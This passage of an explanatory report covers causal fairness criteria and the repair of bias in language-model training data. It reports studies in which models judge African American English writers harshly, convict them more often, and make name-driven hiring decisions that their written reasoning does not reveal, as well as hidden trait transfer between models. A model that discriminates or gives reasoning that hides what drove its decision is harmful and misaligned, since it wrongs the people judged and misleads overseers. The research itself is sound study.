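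extra error = p(1 − p) × average of (difference between the two predictions)²

where p is one group's share of the population. If the groups are equal in size and the best predictions for someone are 80% in one group and 60% in the other, the fair prediction is 70% and the extra error is 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01.

A small tolerance also avoids the lottery. If the bank treats the groups alike at each income level, switching an applicant's race changes the average chance by at most a third of the difference between h and l. A five-point tolerance would therefore let the bank favour high earners by 15 points, compared with 40 under its original formula.

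The lottery result applies to criteria that compare people with identical full records. It does not cover limits on average effects, such as Nabi and Shpitser's, though rules that meet those limits are typically still dominated.

### The general theorem

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every possible population, any rule that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness (a similar criterion) or path-specific fairness is strongly dominated. The proof starts from the undominated rules, which all set one cut-off per group and accept everyone above it. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other, so the college has only one number to adjust. It can meet one condition that way, but these criteria impose several, and it would be a coincidence if the same cut-offs met them all in a given population.

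The remaining criterion, counterfactual predictive parity, requires only that the share of rejected applicants who would have graduated be the same in each group. A college can sometimes meet this criterion with a policy that isn't dominated. But under the paper's assumptions about how graduation chances are distributed, it cannot do so when the target group has a lower average chance of graduating, which is when colleges are most likely to want a remedy.

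The theorem is less damaging to causal criteria in particular than it may seem, because a similar result holds for ordinary equalized odds, which involves no counterfactuals. The theorem also doesn't establish how much better the alternative is. The lottery wastes a great deal, but another dominated rule might be only slightly worse than the best one.

The alternatives also generally need a separate cut-off for each race, which could count as disparate treatment under US law. The bank's better rule approved every disadvantaged high earner but only 229 of the 300 advantaged ones. If the bank had picked 460 of the 500 high earners at random, it could have expected 414 repaid loans but only 184 loans to the disadvantaged group, fewer than under the lottery. A bank that must ignore race might therefore find no alternative that every stakeholder prefers.

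Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that for a broad class of non-causal measures of group fairness, the best compromises between fairness and the decision-maker's interests always use group-specific cut-offs. This holds whether developers repair the data, constrain the training or adjust the finished model. One of their trained models in effect used group-specific cut-offs even without access to the protected attribute.

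The result also shows that an efficient rule can be unfair. Some efficient rules accept people below a cut-off and reject those above it. For example, a bank required to achieve the same repayment rate among borrowers in both groups might lend to the applicants least likely to repay in one of them.

### Who agrees on what counts as better?

The theorem allows stakeholders to disagree about how much diversity matters, but it assumes that they rank the applicants within each group in the same order and agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all. In the college example, everyone ranks applicants by their chance of graduating. If one dean preferred the highest scorers in the target group and another preferred those who had overcome the most poverty, they might not agree on any improvement. The theorem also doesn't cover people who object to the procedure itself, such as someone who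 thinks it wrong to reject a person over a score that poor schooling has lowered, regardless of the overall results.

The argument also assumes that the recorded outcome measures what people care about. If the label is biased, a rule that does better by that label may not be better. Whether this makes the argument circular depends on the kind of bias. Suppose unfair grading cuts every target-group student's chance of graduating by a fifth. Students in the group keep the same ranking, so the theorem covers both the recorded measure and the true one, and some alternative rule is better by both.

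Bias is more serious when it changes the order of people within a group. In the hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness, some of the sickest Black patients may have had low costs because they could not reach a doctor. Ranking by cost would put them behind healthier Black patients with better access. A rule that looked dominated when judged by cost could then be better for health. That would be a reason to find a better label rather than to hold a lottery.

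Even an accurate record of graduation does not show how much admission benefits an applicant. In the simulation, admission raises the chance of graduating from 38% to 50% for someone with the target group's average preparation, and from 62% to 73% for someone with the other group's average. The first applicant gains slightly more, but under the value formula, diversity aside, the college gets 50 points for admitting the first and 73 for the second, because students who would have graduated elsewhere also count. The theorem would still apply if stakeholders counted only the gain, but the alternative they prefer might be a different rule.

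Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend choosing a rule by its expected consequences and openly including any preference for diversity in the formula used to value them. This still requires causal knowledge, but about how decisions affect people rather than the influence of race on those decisions.

The difference matters because equal treatment can leave outcomes unequal. Under the lottery, the target-group applicant with average preparation has a 44% chance of graduating, but she would have had a 68% chance with the other group's opportunities. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) shows that a rule for choosing between two actions can make both decisions and outcomes counterfactually fair only if neither group does better under both actions. In the simulated college, the advantaged group does better whether the college admits or rejects an applicant, so no rule can make both fair.

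### The price of each pathway

A decision-maker who finds full counterfactual fairness too expensive might remove only some of the effects. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, estimate what each removal costs. They build a predictor for every combination of direct, indirect and spurious effects. Each predictor sets the chosen effects to zero and keeps the others at their size in the data. The path-specific excess loss is the increase in prediction error from removing one more effect:

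excess loss = error after removing the effect − error before removing it

The causal fairness/utility ratio measures how much the gap between groups changes for each unit of accuracy lost.

In the loan example, the bank can remove each influence by replacing it with its average. The errors below are squared errors in predicting the bank's past decisions.

| Path removed | Increase in error | Reduction in gap | Reduction per 0.01 of error |
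|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.0025 | 10 points | 40 points |
| Through postcode | 0.0099 | 10 points | 10 points |
| Through income | 0.04 | 8 points | 2 points |

Removing all three paths together increases the error by 0.065, more than the sum of the separate increases (0.052), because the influences overlap. The increase from removing a path therefore depends on which others the bank has already removed. Plečko and Bareinboim average this increase over every possible order of removal, which gives the path's Shapley value.

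They applied this to three datasets: salaries of US government employees in the 2018 census, reoffending in Compas, and defaults in UCI Credit, a credit-card dataset. The protected attribute is race in Compas and sex in the other two. The table gives rounded results. The census figures and the direct effect in Compas come from the May 2024 version by Plečko and Bareinboim.

| Dataset | Effect removed | Loss of accuracy | Change in gap |
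|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Direct | About 0 | 0.20 narrower |
| Census | Indirect | 0.07 | 0.15 narrower |
| Census | Spurious | 0.03 | 0.06 wider |
| Compas | Direct | Negligible | 1 point wider |
| Compas | Indirect | 0.12 | 5 points narrower |
| Compas | Spurious | 0.06 | 3 points narrower |
| UCI Credit | Direct | Not clearly different from 0 | Not clearly different from 0 |
| UCI Credit | Indirect | 0.05 | 1.5 points narrower |
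| UCI Credit | Spurious | Not clearly different from 0 | Not clearly different from 0 |

The census losses are root mean square errors. Both the losses and the gaps are measured in log salary, so 0.20 is roughly a fifth of salary. For the other two datasets, the loss is a fall in AUC. A fall of 0.12 is large, since the AUCs of random guessing and perfect prediction differ by only 0.5.

Removing the direct effect of sex on predicted salaries barely reduced accuracy, while removing the indirect effect of race in Compas reduced it substantially. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that causal fairness and accuracy almost always conflict. They suggest that studies reporting no such conflict often use equalized odds, which a perfect predictor satisfies automatically.

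The ratio can mislead when removing an effect causes no loss. Plečko and Bareinboim set it to zero in that case, so reducing the gap without any loss would get the same score as not reducing it at all. The size of the loss also does not determine whether a path is legitimate. In their UCI Credit example, a hypothetical bank keeps the indirect effect because it considers customers' spending behaviour a fair basis for decisions.

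Biased labels affect these losses too. In the loan example, removing the direct path causes a loss of 0.0025 only because the labels record the officers' preference for the advantaged group.

### Testing on data from a fairer world

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, argue that the whole trade-off comes from testing on biased data. They imagine a world in which the protected attribute has no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. In 25 simulations of credit applications, they generated data for both the real world and this fair one. They trained models on the real data under increasingly strict limits on the gap between groups. Stricter limits made predictions worse on real test data but better on fair test data.

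No such data exist for real applicants, so the researchers approximated them with fair data adaptation and a related method that also matches people by rank. They used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of the White applicants and 48.6% of the Black applicants.

| Data used for training and testing | Gap in predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.1 points | 0.716 |
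| After fair data adaptation | 1.1 points | 0.712 |
| After the related method | 0.6 points | 0.713 |

The gap almost vanished and AUC hardly changed. But the researchers tested each model on labels from its own version of the data, so the AUC figures do not measure performance on the same task. The improvement on fair data also follows largely from their definition of fairness, which assumes that the groups would have equal outcomes in a fair world. A model that predicts equal outcomes should therefore do well on that data.

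Leininger and colleagues justify this assumption by attributing the whole difference between groups to historical discrimination and biased data collection. Even if they are right, the mortgage data include lenders' approval decisions but not repayments, so the experiment cannot show whether the additional borrowers could have kept up their payments.

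## Can discriminatory patterns be removed from the text that trains language models?

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of existing text. The text it learns from is called its pre-training corpus. This corpus has no column for race or sex, and it has no single label because the model learns to predict every word. C4, a public corpus, contains 156 billion words and punctuation marks from 365 million web pages. Nobody recorded who wrote those pages or which groups they describe, so a discriminatory pattern exists only as a tendency across many sentences.

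Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, measured one such tendency in C4. In paragraphs containing the word "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs containing "Arab". A model trained on C4 showed the same preference when asked questions such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The researchers point out that this does not prove the text caused the model's preference. Even if the text did cause it, the word counts reflect both prejudice and accurate reports of war, which anyone repairing the corpus would have to separate.

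### Filtering

Developers often try to remove harmful text before training. The simplest tool is a blocklist. C4's creators deleted every page that contained any word on a list originally written to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus with and without this step, using a statistical model to estimate each page's variety of English.

| Variety of English | Share of pages the blocklist removed |
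|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to groups of pages that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics. Terms for sexual orientation were more likely to appear on removed pages than terms for race or ethnicity, and some of the removed pages that mentioned sexual orientation discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage.

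The rates in the table depend on the model that assigned pages to dialects, and later work casts doubt on that model's accuracy. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African American Language check C4 pages that the same model had assigned to the dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages to which the model gave a 50–60% probability of containing it, but in only 23% of the pages to which it gave a probability above 90%. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% figure therefore partly reflects pages that weren't written in the dialect.

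Newer filters use models instead of word lists. A toxicity classifier, trained on examples that people have marked as toxic or harmless, scores each text, and the developer discards texts that score too high. A quality filter favours text that resembles a trusted source such as Wikipedia. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated language, toxicity and quality filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English.

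Filters can also leave caricatures of the dialect in the data. Of the C4 pages in which the native speakers found features of the dialect, they judged 51% unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some of these came from corporate social media accounts. The native speakers also thought that about a quarter of the pages that passed the blocklist reinforced stereotypes, although they hardly agreed on which ones.

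Which group's mentions are removed most often depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages that mention identifiable people. The C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A quality filter modelled on pages that Reddit users had recommended removed more of the mentions of Western men (44.6%) than of Western women (33.1%). They also surveyed 55 technical reports and found no description of such filtering for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on those models' data.

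*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 blocklist had flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These figures do not measure how often filters flag sentences about each group in general, because the comparison included only sentences that some filter had already flagged. Two students who read 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. That figure is probably too high for ordinary web text, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

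### Swapping "he" and "she"

Counterfactual data augmentation adds text instead of removing it. As *Bias Beyond English* (2025) describes it, the developer copies every sentence that contains a word such as "he", replaces the word with its counterpart, such as "she", and trains the model further on the enlarged set. The replacement changes only the signal of a person's sex, much like sending employers résumés that are identical except for the name.

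Adding a copy of each story with the sexes swapped removes only the direct influence of words such as "she" and "he". Suppose a corpus contains 100 stories about women at work and 100 about men. In these stories, employers promote 30% of the women and 60% of the men. Half of the women and a tenth of the men play netball, which has no bearing on promotion. After the swapped copies are added, "she" and "he" are associated with promotion equally often. But 35% of the netball players are promoted, compared with 49% of everyone else, because most of the players in the original stories were women. A model that learned those rates would predict promotion for 42% of the original women and 48% of the original men. Deleting the pronouns would have the same result, because netball would still be a proxy for sex.

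The method also erases accurate information. If 90 of 100 sentences about nurses use "she", the enlarged set has 100 sentences with each pronoun, and a model trained on it would no longer reflect that most nurses are women. Mechanical swaps can also produce nonsense, such as a man who has just given birth. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, warn that the new sentences may match real text poorly and ignore the social context of the changed word, which can make the model worse at language in general. Their version adds context to the swapped sentences, and they report that it reduces bias without this loss.

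Race is harder to swap in training text than sex because English has no racial pronouns. Swapping names is an alternative, but a name may also suggest age, class or religion. The benefits of swapping also do not necessarily carry over to other languages. *Bias Beyond English* cites an experiment in which training a multilingual model on swapped English sentences increased its bias in French and German.

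### Associations that survive

An older technique gave an early warning that removing the obvious link may leave the rest in place. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words from similar contexts have similar numbers. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured the gender bias of a word w as

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

which is positive for words closer to "he" and negative for words closer to "she". They then adjusted the numbers for words such as "nurse" until the result was zero.

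Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this mostly hid the bias. After the correction, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They took the 1,000 words that had been most biased and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters by similarity alone. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias with 92.5% accuracy. The accuracy was 85.6% for another method, which built the correction into the training of the embeddings. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words also predicted the original gender bias of another 4,000, with accuracies of 89% and 97% for the two methods.

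Gonen and Goldberg worried less about the link between "nurse" and "she" than about models that connect one stereotyped word with another. A résumé screener could use these connections to favour men without relying on pronouns. Language models have since replaced the word embeddings they studied, but later research has found a similar division between obvious and hidden associations in language models.

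### Dialect prejudice

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 language models tweets in African American English and in standardized American English, and asked what the writers were like. In one version of the test, each pair of tweets had the same meaning. The prompts never mentioned race.

The models answered differently when a question named race than when only dialect implied it. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4's top five adjectives were all favourable, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". For writers of African American English, its top five were all unfavourable, including "suspicious" and "aggressive". Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the result.

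The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports on imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a short text by the defendant. Language models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standardized English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standardized English. The test isolates the effect of dialect, though no court works like this.

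Training on human feedback, in which developers adjust a model according to people's ratings of its answers, did not solve the problem. GPT-3.5, which had this training, openly described African Americans much more favourably than its predecessor GPT-3, but its hidden associations were not significantly better. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers recognise open racism and remove it through filtering and feedback, but few look for prejudice against a dialect. The feedback may also be biased. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research finding that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, were on average 4% less accurate on text in African American Language and often gave it lower scores.

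A retest on newer models found the same prejudice. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the models rated the tweets separately, they judged the standard English versions 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations more articulate (0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one). Most other differences were smaller. When both tweets were in the same prompt, as when an employer compares candidates, the differences generally grew, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. Effects were smaller in other versions of LLaMA. All three main models date from 2024, so the newest models may behave differently.

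Kondapally and colleagues also tried to correct LLaMA with a form of counterfactual fairness, training it to give both versions of a tweet the scores it had originally given the standard version. When it rated tweets separately, the differences between versions shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others. When it rated them side by side, the differences shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

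### Tests that disagree

Language models can show hidden bias in word associations as well as in their responses to dialect. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; journal version 2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes with 33,600 prompts. GPT-4 did well on existing bias tests. In 98% of the ambiguous cases on one test, it correctly answered that there was not enough information. But when the researchers asked it to pair each word in a list with "white" or "black", it matched all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

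The word test is easy to overinterpret because "black" has gloomy associations in English unrelated to people. The effect was weaker when the researchers used African or Arab names, and absent for Asian and Hispanic names. Their decision test is better evidence. They had GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then asked it which should apply to be an executive and which a secretary. It more often recommended the White candidate for the executive job.

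Experiments with résumés have found the opposite preference. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés under different names and told them not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias in a simple version of the task. When the prompt also described a real company or included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

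This bias was not visible in the models' written reasoning. In one test, changing the name reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and neither race nor gender appeared in its reasoning. The bias also remained when the researchers removed the company's statements about diversity from the prompt.

Other résumé studies report smaller effects. Karvonen and Marks cite a large 2025 study by An and colleagues that found differences of 1–2%. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), an early-stage experiment that used a model as a recruiter, found that the model gave minimal weight to gender and ethnicity.

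The models tested by Karvonen and Marks also favoured applicants whose only racial signal was membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college. These conflicts therefore cannot be explained entirely by developers training models to treat obvious signals of race carefully but missing subtle ones. A name, a college and a dialect may each carry different associations in the training text. An auditor who tested only names could conclude that a model favours Black applicants, and miss that it penalises those whose covering letters contain features of African American English.

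### Traits that pass through harmless data

Filters and swaps both require someone to identify the words that carry a pattern. Research on subliminal learning suggests that this is not always possible when one model's output trains another. In the original experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes picked up the obsession and showed it even when it was not asked for its favourite animal.

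A filter that looks for mentions of cats would find nothing to remove from those numbers. If prejudice can spread in the same way, a developer could remove every offensive sentence from a model's output and still pass the prejudice on to a model trained on that output. The cat experiment does not show that racial or sexual bias spreads this way.

Researchers also disagree about how widely subliminal learning occurs. They have observed it in GPT-4o, models of the GPT-4.1 class, and small versions of Qwen and Gemma, always when training an existing model further. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. If that is right, subliminal learning may matter little for pre-training, which normally adjusts the whole model.

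### Tracing the effect inside a model

Swapping a name in a prompt is an intervention. A researcher can run the same language model twice on the same résumé, changing only the name, and observe both outcomes, which is not possible with people.

The researcher can also intervene on the model's internal components. Suppose a model recommends interviews for 70% of a set of résumés with White-sounding names, and for 76% of the same résumés with Black-sounding names. The researcher runs the résumés with White-sounding names again, but sets one component to the values it had in the run with Black-sounding names. If the rate rises to 75%, that component can transmit 5 of the 6 percentage points of difference. This is an indirect effect, like the effect of race through income, but the mediator is part of the model. Vig and colleagues used this approach, called causal mediation analysis, in a 2020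 study of gender bias in language models.

Some path-specific effects cannot be identified in data about people because a variable, called a recanting witness, would have to take different values along different paths. Researchers can avoid this problem in a language model by setting a component to one value for one path and a different value for another. However, these paths connect parts of the model rather than variables such as race, income and postcode, so finding the component that transmits a preference does not show whether the preference is justified.

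Karvonen and Marks used a related method to remove the preference. At each layer of the model, they:

1. averaged the internal activity for texts about each of two groups, such as Black and White people
2. took the difference between the averages, rescaled it, and treated it as the direction u that represents race
3. found the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction
4. moved the model's activity v to the midpoint whenever it processed a résumé.

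The last step is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

with a similar correction for gender. It resembles the repair that Gonen and Goldberg criticised, since both adjust a single direction. But Karvonen and Marks checked the model's decisions instead of only the direction they had changed. In four open models, the bias fell below 2.5 percentage points, usually below 1. The correction also worked when a college was the only sign of race, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts that stated race openly or signalled it through names. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

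### Changing the data or the model

Editing a trained model is cheaper than building a new corpus and repeating pre-training, and developers can test the result immediately. They can also limit the edit to one use, such as hiring, and leave the model's knowledge of race and sex intact for others. But an edit works reliably only in situations like those in the tests, and it requires access to the model's internal workings. An employer who rents a commercial model usually has to rely on prompts, which failed in Karvonen and Marks's more realistic tests.

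Changing the corpus affects every later use, including those the removed text would have helped. A model that has seen little African American English will probably understand its speakers less well. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite evidence that removing toxic text from pre-training data makes models worse at recognising toxicity. Leaving the text in and correcting the model later avoids these losses, though neither human feedback nor the fine-tuning by Kondapally and colleagues has worked reliably for dialect.

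None of these studies of filtering, augmentation or dialect separates the associations in a pre-training corpus that arise through legitimate paths from those that arise through discriminatory ones. Kondapally and colleagues come closest to a causal criterion, but they apply it to a trained model and don't allow dialect to influence the scores in any way.

The bank can decide that income is admissible because it knows that the decision is about a loan. A path-specific repair of a corpus would be harder to specify, because a corpus is used for thousands of tasks and the same association can be legitimate in one and discriminatory in another. For example, the link between "nurse" and "she" helps a model estimate how many of a hospital's staff were women in 1950, but it should not affect which applicants the hospital interviews today.
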